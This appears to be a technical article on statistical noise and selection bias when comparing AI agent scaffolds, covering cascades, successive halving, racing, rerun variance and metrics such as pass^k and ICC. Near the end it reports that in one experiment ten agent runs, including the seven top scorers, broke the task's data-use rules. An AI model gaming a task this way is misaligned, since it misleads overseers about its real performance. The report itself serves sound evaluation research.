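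A promotion threshold has the same effect in a cascade. If a scaffold passes with true performance only just above the threshold, luck probably raised its first-stage score, so that score is a poor estimate of how it will do in the next stage.

### A cascade for fifty scaffolds

In this hypothetical calculation, fifty scaffolds all have a true accuracy of 30% on a 30-question exam and the same run noise as the majority-vote scaffold that Gideoni and colleagues measured on AIME 2025. Each scaffold takes the exam three times. The developer promotes the ten with the highest scores, sets those scores aside, and reruns each scaffold ten times. The one that scores highest in those reruns then takes the exam another ten times.

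| Test | Scaffolds | Runs each | Executions | Run noise (points) | Top score too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 50 | 3 | 4,500 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Second stage | 10 | 10 | 3,000 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Rerun of the winner | 1 | 10 | 300 | 1.2 | 0 |
| No cascade | 50 | 10 | 15,000 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

The top scorer in the first stage gets about 35%, and the ten promoted scaffolds average about 33%. When they run again, their average falls back to 30%. The best of the ten new scores is still inflated, at about 32%, because the developer uses those scores to choose a scaffold. Only the last rerun, which isn't used to choose, is free of selection bias.

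The two selection stages take 7,500 executions, half as many as testing all fifty scaffolds ten times. Gideoni and colleagues published the same saving for a cascade that reruns the top 20%. In general, the cost of a two-stage cascade, as a share of the cost of giving every scaffold the larger test, is

$$\frac{R_1}{R_2}+f$$

where R₁ and R₂ are the runs per scaffold in the two stages and f is the share promoted. Here it is 0.3 + 0.2. Promoting only the top 10% would reduce the cost to 40%, but no promotion rule can bring it below 30% while every scaffold starts with three runs. At the 1 to 10 dollars per scaffold that Gideoni and colleagues estimate for a test of about the first stage's size, the two stages would cost very roughly 80 to 830 dollars.

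A cascade can't find a better scaffold when all fifty are equal. If their true accuracies have a spread of 3 points, testing every scaffold ten times picks a winner whose true accuracy is 6.2 points above the average. The cascade's winner is also a little over 6 points above average, with half as many executions. Dividing the same 7,500 executions evenly, with five runs per scaffold, gives a winner 5.8 points above average. In this example, the cascade mainly saves executions, and its winner is only modestly better than the one from an even split.

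All these figures describe accuracy on one exam. If the 3-point spread came only from how well each scaffold happened to suit these 30 questions, reruns would confirm the winner's 6-point lead, but the lead would disappear on a new exam.

### Losing a good scaffold early

Noise can also push a good scaffold below the promotion line. With noise of 2.2 points, a scaffold whose true accuracy is 3 points above the line scores below it about 9% of the time. Later stages can't correct this wrongful elimination because the scaffold isn't tested again.

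The table gives the chance of eliminating a good scaffold on the same exam, assuming a fixed promotion line. When the top ten scaffolds are promoted, the line moves a little with the other scores, but with fifty scaffolds this makes little difference.

| True accuracy above the line | 1 run | 3 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 40% | 33% | 21% |
| 3 points | 22% | 9% | 0.7% |
| 5 points | 10% | 1.3% | under 0.1% |

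Three runs screen reasonably well for differences of 5 points but poorly for differences of 1 point. Dropping a top scaffold matters little if others are almost as good. The serious risk is dropping one that is clearly better than the rest because the first test is too short to show it.

Medical researchers face a similar problem in drop-the-losers trials, which start with several treatments and continue with the most promising. Bowden and Glimm (2013), in *Conditionally unbiased and near unbiased estimation of the selected treatment mean*, suggest dropping treatments over several stages when keeping only the leader after one early analysis would be too likely to lose the best treatment. But each extra stage adds another chance of losing it. A scaffold with a 9% chance of being dropped at each of three independent stages has about a 25% chance of being dropped overall. Later stages therefore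 need more runs than earlier ones to keep their errors small.

Wrongful elimination also distorts a search's records. In the fifty-scaffold example, the first-stage scores of the forty rejected scaffolds average 0.8 points below their true accuracy. *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) describes a less obvious case, in which a company tests prototypes of an online service and stops a test early as soon as the results look good enough. The measured revenue of a rejected prototype is too low on average, even though early stopping makes a prototype's measured revenue too high when averaged over all outcomes. Similarly, if a scaffold search gives old scores to its meta-agent, the meta-agent may be less likely to build on designs that scored low only by chance.

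### Why more candidates need stricter stages

Adding candidates makes the best scaffold less likely to get the top score. Suppose one scaffold's true accuracy is 5 points higher than that of its rivals, which are all equally good, and each scaffold is run on the benchmark three times. With 49 rivals, the best scaffold has about a 50% chance of getting the top score. With 499 rivals, the chance falls to a little under 25%, because the luckiest rival now scores almost 7 points above its true accuracy.

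Keeping the same promotion share also makes the later stage less reliable. If a developer promotes the top 20% of 500 scaffolds, 100 enter the second stage, which then requires 30,000 executions. Among 100 equally good scaffolds, the highest ten-run score is about 3.1 points too high, compared with 1.9 points among ten.

If the developer promoted only ten of the 500 scaffolds, the overstatement would return to 1.9 points, but the promotion line would rise from 1.9 to 4.6 points above the true accuracy of the ordinary scaffolds. The one scaffold that is 5 points better would then miss the cut 43% of the time, up from 8%.

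A middle stage is a better compromise. The developer can promote 100 scaffolds, run each three more times, and promote ten of those on the new scores alone. The better scaffold then fails to reach the last stage about 24% of the time. The middle stage adds 9,000 executions, for a total of 57,000, compared with 75,000 for testing all 100 scaffolds ten times. Gideoni and colleagues advise making a cascade stricter as the number of scaffolds grows. In practice, this means collecting more evidence as well as raising the promotion threshold, because a higher threshold alone would reject too many good scaffolds.

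### Fresh scores or pooled scores

After the second stage, the developer can judge the finalists by their new scores alone or pool these with the first-stage scores. In the fifty-scaffold example, pooling gives each finalist 13 runs instead of ten and reduces the run noise from 1.2 to 1.1 points. But the finalists' first-stage scores are about 3 points too high on average, because the developer promoted them for scoring high. These scores make up 3/13 of the pooled score, so they raise it by 0.7 points. Picking the winner adds more bias, which leaves the top pooled score about 2.2 points too high, compared with 1.9 for the top new score.

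Pooling helps little here because the first stage was small. If the true spread is 3 points, choosing among 50 scaffolds on 13 runs instead of 10 improves the winner's true accuracy by 0.1 points. Pooling helps more when the stages are closer in size, because ignoring the first stage would then discard a large share of the evidence.

Geneticists have compared separate and pooled analysis of the stages in studies that test thousands of genetic markers on some participants and then test the most promising markers on others. Pan, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Robust joint analysis allowing for model uncertainty in two-stage genetic association studies*, note that analysing the stages separately often loses efficiency. In simulated arthritis data with 9,187 markers, *Joint analysis of case-parents trio and unrelated case-control designs* used a slightly higher threshold for pooled results, 4.547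 instead of 4.512, to keep the same false-positive rate. Pooling still found more significant markers near the major genes. A developer can likewise pool early scores with later ones, as long as the final test accounts for the earlier selection.

Pooling scores from both stages can overstate the winner's accuracy. In the simplest drop-the-losers trial, only the top treatment goes on to the second stage. *Empirical Bayes estimation of the selected treatment mean for two-stage drop-the-loser trials* says that the ordinary pooled estimate for this treatment is too high, potentially by a lot. *The benefits of covariate adjustment for adaptive multi-arm designs* describes the estimate from the second stage alone as unbiased but inefficient. If a developer promoted only the top scorer out of fifty equally accurate scaffolds, that scaffold's pooled score would be 1.2 points too high on average,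 while its second-stage score would be unbiased without another rerun.

Statisticians have also found ways to combine data from both stages without bias. When only one candidate advances, they subtract a correction from the pooled estimate, and the correction is larger when the candidate narrowly beat the runner-up. Bowden and Glimm extended this approach to trials with several stages, where repeated selection makes the most efficient correction much harder to derive. For a scaffold, another ten runs are simpler and take only 300 executions.

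In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate errors in choosing a candidate from errors in reporting its accuracy. They define regret as the true accuracy lost by deploying a candidate other than the best one. The winner's score can be compared with its own true accuracy or with the best candidate's, and the difference between the two errors equals the regret. In their simulations of two-option experiments, choosing by the uncorrected average worked best. For estimating the winner's own value, that average did best only when the options differed greatly. When they were similar, choosing on one part of the data and estimating on another gave better estimates.

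A sensible rule for a cascade is therefore to pool scores across stages when choosing the winner and to report only the results of a new rerun. Pooled scores are comparable only among scaffolds that went through the same stages, so a developer who goes back to a rejected scaffold should test it as thoroughly as the finalists.

### Successive halving

The fifty-scaffold cascade uses round numbers for its stages, whereas successive halving, also called sequential halving, sets them by a fixed rule. *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced the method for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player has a limited number of pulls to find the slot machine with the highest average payout. When comparing scaffolds, each scaffold is a machine and each execution is a pull.

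The procedure for n scaffolds and a budget of B executions is as follows.

1. Divide the budget equally among log₂ n rounds, rounding the number of rounds up.
2. In each round, divide that round's executions equally among the remaining scaffolds.
3. Rank the scaffolds by their average scores and drop the lower half.
4. Repeat until one scaffold remains.

With fifty scaffolds and 7,500 executions, there are six rounds of about 1,250 executions each.

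| Round | Scaffolds | New executions per scaffold | Total per scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 3 | 13 | 96 | 171 |
| 4 | 7 | 178 | 349 |
| 5 | 4 | 312 | 661 |
| 6 | 2 | 625 | 1,286 |

The versions in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) and *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026) both keep results from earlier rounds. *Halve-Then-Greedy* also proves that a large enough finite budget keeps the chance of error below a chosen level. Pooling results across rounds matters more here than in the two-stage cascade, because by the last round more than half of the evidence about the two finalists comes from earlier rounds.

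The standard analysis assumes that the list of scaffolds is fixed at the start and that each execution is an independent draw around a constant accuracy. A developer can approximate the second assumption by drawing a random question for each execution. Because the list is fixed, the analysis doesn't cover a search that keeps writing new scaffolds in response to the scores, although the developer can still apply successive halving to one batch or to the final choice. The developer also has to know the budget in advance; otherwise, Jamieson and Talwalkar suggest starting with a small budget and doubling it after each attempt.

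Let Δᵢ be the accuracy gap between the best scaffold and the one ranked i-th. *Nonlinear Sequential Accepts and Rejects for Identification of Top Arms* (2017) gives the guarantee for K scaffolds and T executions as

$$P(\text{wrong choice})\le 3\log_2 K\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{T}{8H_2\log_2 K}\right),\qquad H_2=\max_{i\ge 2}\frac{i}{\Delta_i^{2}}$$

H₂ measures how hard the choice is. If one of fifty scaffolds leads all the others by 5 points, H₂ is 50/0.05² = 20,000, and the formula guarantees an error rate below 5% only after more than five million executions. In practice far fewer would be enough, since a paired comparison can often detect a 5-point gap with several hundred questions per scaffold. The guarantee is a poor tool for setting a budget because it has to hold for any scores between 0 and 1. It is more useful for showing how the required budget grows as the gaps shrink. For example,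 halving every gap quadruples the budget.

The formula also helps to explain why dropping scaffolds early saves the most money when the search produces many bad ones. If the fifty scaffolds are spaced one point apart, H₂ is again 20,000. The closest rival is only a point behind the leader, but most of the others are so far behind that a few executions are enough to reject them. Without dropping any, a developer would have to test all fifty as thoroughly as the closest two require, and the corresponding figure would be 50/0.01² = 500,000. With one leader and 49 equal rivals, the figure is 20,000 for both methods, because every rival is equally hard to reject.

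Jamieson and Talwalkar used their method to choose settings for machine-learning models, stopping the training of poor models early. They typically reached comparable test accuracy about ten times faster than with standard methods. That result doesn't transfer directly to scaffolds, because a model's score approaches a final value during training, whereas a scaffold's score varies by chance.

The early rounds are the least reliable for comparing scaffolds. In the example, the first round eliminates half the scaffolds after 25 executions each. If the questions are drawn at random, the measured accuracy of a scaffold with a true accuracy of 30% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a scaffold 10 points above the cutoff is eliminated about 14% of the time. Giving every scaffold the same questions reduces the error in their ranking, but a developer with a small budget may still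 do better with fewer rounds and a longer first test.

*Hyperband* (2016) runs successive halving several times. Some runs start with many candidates and few tests for each, while others start with fewer candidates and more tests for each. This takes more testing than running the best version alone, but the developer doesn't have to guess in advance which version that is.

### Racing and gaps too small to matter

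Racing drops a scaffold only when there is enough evidence against it, whereas successive halving drops half the scaffolds on schedule, even if their scores are almost equal. In a Hoeffding race, a method that Maron and Moore introduced in the early 1990s, the developer runs all remaining scaffolds on one question at a time. After each question, the developer computes an interval around each scaffold's average score and drops any scaffold whose whole interval lies below the leader's. The race ends when one scaffold remains or the budget runs out.

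The intervals have to allow for repeated checks. As the University of Washington's *Lecture 4* on bandit problems explains, a developer who keeps checking an ordinary significance test will eventually find a difference by mistake. For n candidates after t executions each, a suitable interval extends on either side of the average by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4nt^{2}/\delta)}{2t}}$$

where δ limits the chance that any interval ever misses its true value. With these intervals, the best candidate stays in the race with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of executions needed to drop a rival grows roughly with 1/Δ², so clearly bad scaffolds leave early.

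This protection against wrongful elimination requires many executions. With fifty scaffolds and δ = 5%, the interval after 300 executions extends 18 points each way, so a scaffold has to trail the leader by 36 points before it is eliminated. Even after 3,000 executions, it has to trail by about 13 points. Hoeffding's inequality requires only that scores lie between 0 and 1, and this version doesn't use the fact that the scaffolds answer the same questions.

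The irace package, which López-Ibáñez and colleagues described in 2016, tunes the settings of algorithms by racing candidates on the same problem instances. It drops those that a statistical test finds significantly worse, then creates new candidates similar to the survivors for another race. This can reject weak candidates much sooner, but because the testing is repeated, the nominal error rate of each test doesn't apply to the whole procedure. A developer who races scaffolds this way still needs to rerun the winner independently.

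Two nearly equal scaffolds can keep a race going until the money runs out. In *Revisiting Simple Regret*, Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2022) object to making the single best candidate the goal of selection on a fixed budget, because the chance of missing it depends on the gap between the top two, which usually can't be measured without a very large sample. They instead study the chance of choosing a candidate more than ε worse than the best.

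They prove that ordinary successive halving does well by this standard without needing ε as an input. They divide their measure of difficulty by the number of candidates within ε/2 of the best, because any of these would be a good choice. For fifty scaffolds one point apart, allowing a loss of up to 3 points reduces the measure from 20,000 to about 1,560. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the developer needs about a thirteenth as many executions. For budgets too small to test every candidate even once, they also offer a version that runs successive halving on random subsets.

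Ranking and selection, a branch of statistics that Berman and colleagues trace to work by Bechhofer in 1954, makes the tolerance part of the plan. The developer sets the smallest lead that matters, δ*, and the required chance of choosing the best scaffold when its lead is at least that large. The hardest case is then one in which every rival is exactly δ* behind. If one run has a standard deviation of σ, each scaffold needs

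$$R=\left(\frac{h\,\sigma}{\delta^{*}}\right)^{2}$$

runs, where h depends on the number of scaffolds and the required chance. For ten scaffolds and a 90% chance, h is about 2.98.

On the 30-question exam in the cascade example, σ is 3.9 points. A developer who cares about leads of 5 points needs six runs of each finalist. A 3-point lead requires 15 runs of each, and a 1-point lead requires 134. The ten runs in the second stage are enough for a lead of about 3.7 points. A developer who runs a race can apply the same tolerance and stop once the remaining scaffolds are close enough that any of them would do.

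## How much an agent's score changes when it is run again

To plan a cascade, a developer needs to estimate how much an agent's score varies between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measures this variation using 60,000 runs of coding agents.

### Ten runs of each agent

They tested three models. Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized open model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with further training on coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. They put each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and ran each pair at its recommended temperature and at temperature zero, which makes twelve configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the mean score and the standard deviation between runs.

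| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 23.9% ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% ± 1.2 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 34.9% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8% ± 1.6 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Devstral-2 with nano-agent at temperature zero had the widest gap, with scores from 60.6% to 66.6%.

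If two equally good agents both have the median standard deviation of 1.5 points and run once each, their scores will differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time. Gains of this size from single runs are therefore weak evidence. Some differences are far too large to be noise. Devstral-2 scored 29 points higher with nano-agent than with R2E-Gym, a gap that one run of each would have been enough to detect. Part of that gap may come from the limit on tool calls, which was 500 for nano-agent and 100 for R2E-Gym.

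The same noise causes a larger error when a search picks the scaffold with the highest score. If fifty equally good scaffolds each ran once on all 500 tasks, the top score would be about 3.4 points too high on average. Few searches have the budget for 500 tasks per scaffold. With 50 similar tasks, the standard deviation of each score would be about 4.7 points, and the top score would be nearly 11 points too high on average.

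### How identical runs diverge

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. In an agent, that text includes the results of earlier tool calls. One different token can therefore change the next tool call and its result, which all later tokens depend on.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token and found that they typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median point of divergence was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero.

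In one of their examples, the agent had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run guessed the right file path and searched only that file, but it inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the syntax, and it failed the task. The second run searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task. These runs show how a small difference can lead to different actions, though a single pair can't prove that the wording caused the failure.

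When two runs of the same task diverge, they usually still end with the same result. A standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points on 500 tasks implies that two runs get different results on a little over a fifth of the tasks and the same result on the rest.

### Why temperature zero doesn't help

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation between runs for any of the six pairs of model and scaffold, even though a model at temperature zero always picks its most probable token and so should produce identical text in identical runs. The standard deviation rose for four of the pairs, although ten runs are too few to show that the rise is real. Temperature zero also made DeepSWE-preview much worse, lowering its score with nano-agent by 11 points.

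Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one ranks first. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab for why the order changes. A server usually processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect how the hardware groups its additions. The result of a request can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

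Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the underlying routines so that batch size no longer affects the output. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this gave 1,000 identical outputs from a small model but reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, later cut the loss to about 34%. *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74% with such routines and proposes padding every batch to a fixed size instead. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that the lost throughput may be why developers use deterministic serving mostly for debugging and verification.

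Batching isn't the only cause of variation between runs. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes tests in which each request was sent alone, so batches couldn't vary, but outputs still differed when the server reused stored work from an earlier prompt. It also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

Comparisons between scaffolds would still involve luck even if output were perfectly repeatable. Each scaffold's score would still depend on chance details of wording, and reruns could no longer average out their effects, as in Miller's true/false example.

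The machines that run the agent's code can also change its score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different resource limits. Its success rate was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. A moderate increase in resources mainly prevented crashes, while a large increase let the agent use memory-intensive methods. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed scores changing with the time of day but did not measure the effect.

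Reruns on the same machine can't average out the effect of a resource limit, because it affects every run. A developer should keep the limits fixed through all stages of a cascade and run competing scaffolds at the same times. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to recalibrate time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

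### How many runs detect a given gain

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs per agent from the standard deviation σ of a full-benchmark score and the true gain Δ:

$$n=2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^{2}$$

The table gives their results for 80% power at the 5% significance level, using the lowest, median and highest standard deviations from their experiments.

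| True gain | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the median, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs of each agent, or 9,000 executions for the pair. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 runs of each, or 36,000 executions. The formula assumes σ is known, so a developer who plans only one or two runs has to estimate it from earlier data.

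These numbers account only for run noise on the same 500 tasks, so they don't show that the better agent would also score higher on new tasks. If the difference between two agents' success probabilities varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, question noise adds a standard error of 0.9 points. Even with unlimited reruns, the developer then couldn't reliably detect a gain below about 2.5 points on new tasks of the same kind.

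### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs also make it possible to measure how consistent an agent is. The metric pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, each averaged over the tasks. If an agent solved a task in c of m runs, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k},\qquad \text{pass@}k=1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

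For a task that the agent solved in 4 of 10 runs, pass@2 is 67% and pass^2 is 13%.

DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. Its pass@5, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts, was 52.9%, and its pass^5, the share solved in all five, was 15.5%. About 37% of tasks would therefore give mixed results over five attempts. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. If the agent always got the same result on the same task, both would be 34.4%. The measured figures fall between these two cases.

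A high pass@k is useful only if something, such as a set of software tests, can pick out the successful attempt. When nobody checks the agent's work, pass^k is more relevant. The two metrics can favour different systems. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) ran seven current models five times each on 100 new software tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and in all five runs on 9. The corresponding counts for GPT-6 Astra were 36 and 15, so Claude Opus 5.5 had the higher pass@5 and GPT-6 Astra the higher pass^5.

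On hard tasks, an agent can solve many more problems at least once than it solves in every run. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 11 of the 34 hardest tasks in at least one of three runs, but only one task in all three.

### Steady totals from unsteady tasks

An agent's total score can stay almost the same while its results on individual tasks change a lot. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) studied a language model that controls a simulated robot arm and improves by having the text of its scaffold rewritten. Before trying any improvements, Yang and Xu ran the starting scaffold three times on 51 tasks. It solved 30, 30 and 31 of them, but 20 tasks were solved in some runs and failed in others. On average, two runs had different outcomes on about 26% of the tasks.

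The three totals make the agent look steadier than it is. Their standard deviation is only 0.6 tasks, but a 26% chance that a task's result changes between runs implies a standard deviation of about 2.6. The agent could easily have solved 27 or 33 tasks in another run. A developer with only a few runs should therefore estimate how much the total varies from the results on each task, rather than from the totals.

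Yang and Xu used the 26% figure to plan their tests. With one run of each scaffold on 33 tasks, the smallest gain they could detect with 80% power was about 25 points. With three runs of each, it was 14 points. Like the power table, these figures account only for run noise and not for a change that helps on some tasks more than others.

Other agents show the same pattern. *AgentLens* (2026) tested the model GLM-5.1 five times and reports a standard deviation of only 0.94 points on a 100-point scale, although 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. In the experiment by Vrdoljak and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 had the least consistent results on individual tasks but the narrowest run-to-run interval, ±0.4 points. Its variation within tasks implies an interval of at least ±1.5 points, so its total scores from the five runs were probably close together by luck.

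### Intraclass correlation

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation (ICC) alongside accuracy. The ICC is the share of the variance in individual results that comes from differences between questions, and it is the same quantity as the correlation ρ in the design effect. It equals $\sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$, where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between questions and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between runs on the same question. The ICC is 1 if a scaffold always gets the same result on the same question, and 0 if its chance of success is the same on every question.

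They ran most of their agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool use, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information. On GAIA, the ICC ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. They found that the ICC settled after 8 to 16 runs on more structured tasks and after 32 or more runs on complex reasoning.

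Those run counts probably reflect how they estimated the ICC. They calculated $\sigma_b^2$ from the spread of the question averages, but an average over T runs still contains run noise with variance $\sigma_w^2/T$. This inflates the ICC when T is small. For GPT-4o on GAIA's middle level, the ICC was 0.662 after 64 runs. The leftover noise alone would raise it to about 0.71 with two runs and 0.67 with eight, close to the reported 0.706 and 0.675. Subtracting $\sigma_w^2/T$ removes most of this bias, so a pilot with many questions may need only a few runs of each.

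An agent can have a higher ICC and still have more run noise. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-5 had an ICC of 0.629, about twice GPT-4o's, which Mustahsan and colleagues interpret as greater consistency. But their figures imply a within-question variance ($\sigma_w^2$) of 0.094 for GPT-5 and only 0.044 for GPT-4o. With 26 questions in that level, the noise in a single run's score would be about 6 points for GPT-5 and 4 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o solved only 6.6% of the questions, so its results had little room to vary. A developer choosing the number of reruns therefore needs $\sigma_w^2$, not just the ICC.

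They also argue that an accuracy gain is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. With search, GPT-5 scored 77% on FRAMES and GPT-4o scored 64%, but GPT-5 had the lower ICC. A developer following their rule would distrust this gain, even though very little run noise remains after 64 runs. The standard error of the paired difference is a better test.

The ICC can also compare variation between agents with variation between runs, in which case it plays the same role as the shrinkage factor h², the share of a candidate's measured lead that is real on average. In *Business Arena* (2026), where models compete in a simulated marketplace, this ICC was 0.893 for scores averaged over five runs and 0.944 for scores averaged over ten. Scaffolds built around the same model probably differ less in score than these models do, so a larger share of a scaffold's lead after five runs would be luck.

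### Do stronger models vary less?

The best agent in the 60,000-execution study solved about 64% of SWE-bench Verified, and current models are much stronger. Vrdoljak and colleagues note that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 after an audit found serious problems in 59.4% of 138 audited tasks.

How much an agent's score varies between runs depends mainly on how many tasks it solves in some runs and fails in others, so the variation should shrink as the agent approaches a perfect score. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 desktop computer tasks five times and averaged 90.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs. With 500 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be about 0.6 points.

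Scores again vary somewhat between runs when the tasks are harder. The intervals reported by Vrdoljak and colleagues imply that the score from a single run on their 100 tasks has a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.2 points, depending on the model. For the median agent in the older study, the standard deviation would be about 3.4 points on 100 tasks. The newer models are steadier on this measure, but part of the reduction probably comes from partial credit, which turns many all-or-nothing changes into smaller ones.

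For these models, the choice of tasks caused more uncertainty than variation between runs. The 95% intervals for uncertainty from the choice of tasks were ±3.3 to ±5.5 points, two to ten times as wide as those for variation between runs. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points after five runs each, but the paired interval for the difference went from −1.4 to 9.7 points. Unlimited reruns would narrow that interval by only about 10%, so separating the two models would take more tasks.

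*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, ran eight agents three times each. The standard deviation of each agent's score was between 0.6 and 3.9 points. The top two agents and the last one kept their places in every round, while some of those in between swapped. That is roughly as much stability as a cascade's first stage needs, since it only has to separate strong candidates from weak ones.

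Reruns matter most when a developer cares about a single job, because noise can't average out across tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six agent-model pairs 52 times each on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairs. When they compared pairs using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Detecting the differences they saw between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

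Rule-breaking, as well as luck, produced high scores in that experiment. Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's rules about which data the program could use. With those ten excluded, keeping the best of three runs still gave a reliably better program, although three runs were too few to show which agent was better.

How much an agent's score varies between runs also depends on how it finds improvements. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports four runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on each of six scientific machine-learning problems. Gains from routine engineering were similar each time, but on one problem the gain depended on an unusual change to the training objective, which the agent found in only two of the four runs. A scaffold that sometimes makes such discoveries can get an ordinary score in a single cheap test, so a cascade could easily drop it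 at the first stage.

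## The experiment that tested a cascade on competition mathematics

Gideoni and colleagues tested how run noise affects a scaffold search. They ran three search methods on AIME questions, reran the winning scaffolds to see whether they would score as well again, and then added a cascade to the simplest method.

### The three searches

All three methods wrote scaffolds for GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and each scaffold could call the model at most ten times per question. Each scaffold attempted the 30 questions of AIME 2024 three times, and the search kept or discarded it based on its average score. Gideoni and colleagues then tested the winning scaffolds on AIME 2025.

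*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced ADAS. Its meta-agent reads an archive of earlier scaffolds and their scores, describes a new design and writes the code. It reviews the draft twice, checking for novelty and mistakes, before the scaffold runs on the selection set. If the code crashes, the meta-agent can try to repair it up to five times. Weak designs stay in the archive because the meta-agent may reuse parts of them in a later scaffold.

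Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) of Sakana AI described *ShinkaEvolve* as a way to search with far fewer evaluations. It picks a parent program from its archive, usually favouring high scorers, and has a language model edit it, rewrite it or combine it with another program. It rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones.

ShinkaEvolve also adjusts how often it uses each of several language models. A model that writes a scaffold scoring r earns credit of

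$$\exp\bigl(\max(r-r_b,\,0)\bigr)-1$$

where $r_b$ is the parent's score or the starting program's, whichever is higher. A lucky score earns credit and an unlucky one costs nothing, so run noise can affect which model writes the next scaffold.

Random sampling, the baseline that never shows the model any scores, has none of this machinery.

| Method | Models writing the scaffolds | Size of the search |
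|---|---|---|
| ADAS | GPT-4o | 30 generations, up to 90 evaluations |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 generations, about 60 evaluated scaffolds |
| Random sampling | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 evaluated scaffolds |

Random sampling had the fewest evaluations, but the model that wrote its scaffolds may have been better than the one ADAS used. Gideoni and colleagues tried ADAS with Gemini 2.5 Pro and got worse results, because many of the scaffolds failed while trying to draw plots or run code. They recommend that competing methods use the same models, but the methods in this comparison did not.

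### Scores that fell on the next exam

The searched scaffolds all scored more than 10 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while majority votes lost only about 5 points. Gideoni and colleagues think the 2025 exam was probably harder. GPT-4.1-nano's training data may also have included the 2024 questions, since the model's knowledge cutoff is June 2024. Both explanations apply to majority votes too, so neither easily explains why the searched scaffolds' scores fell more.

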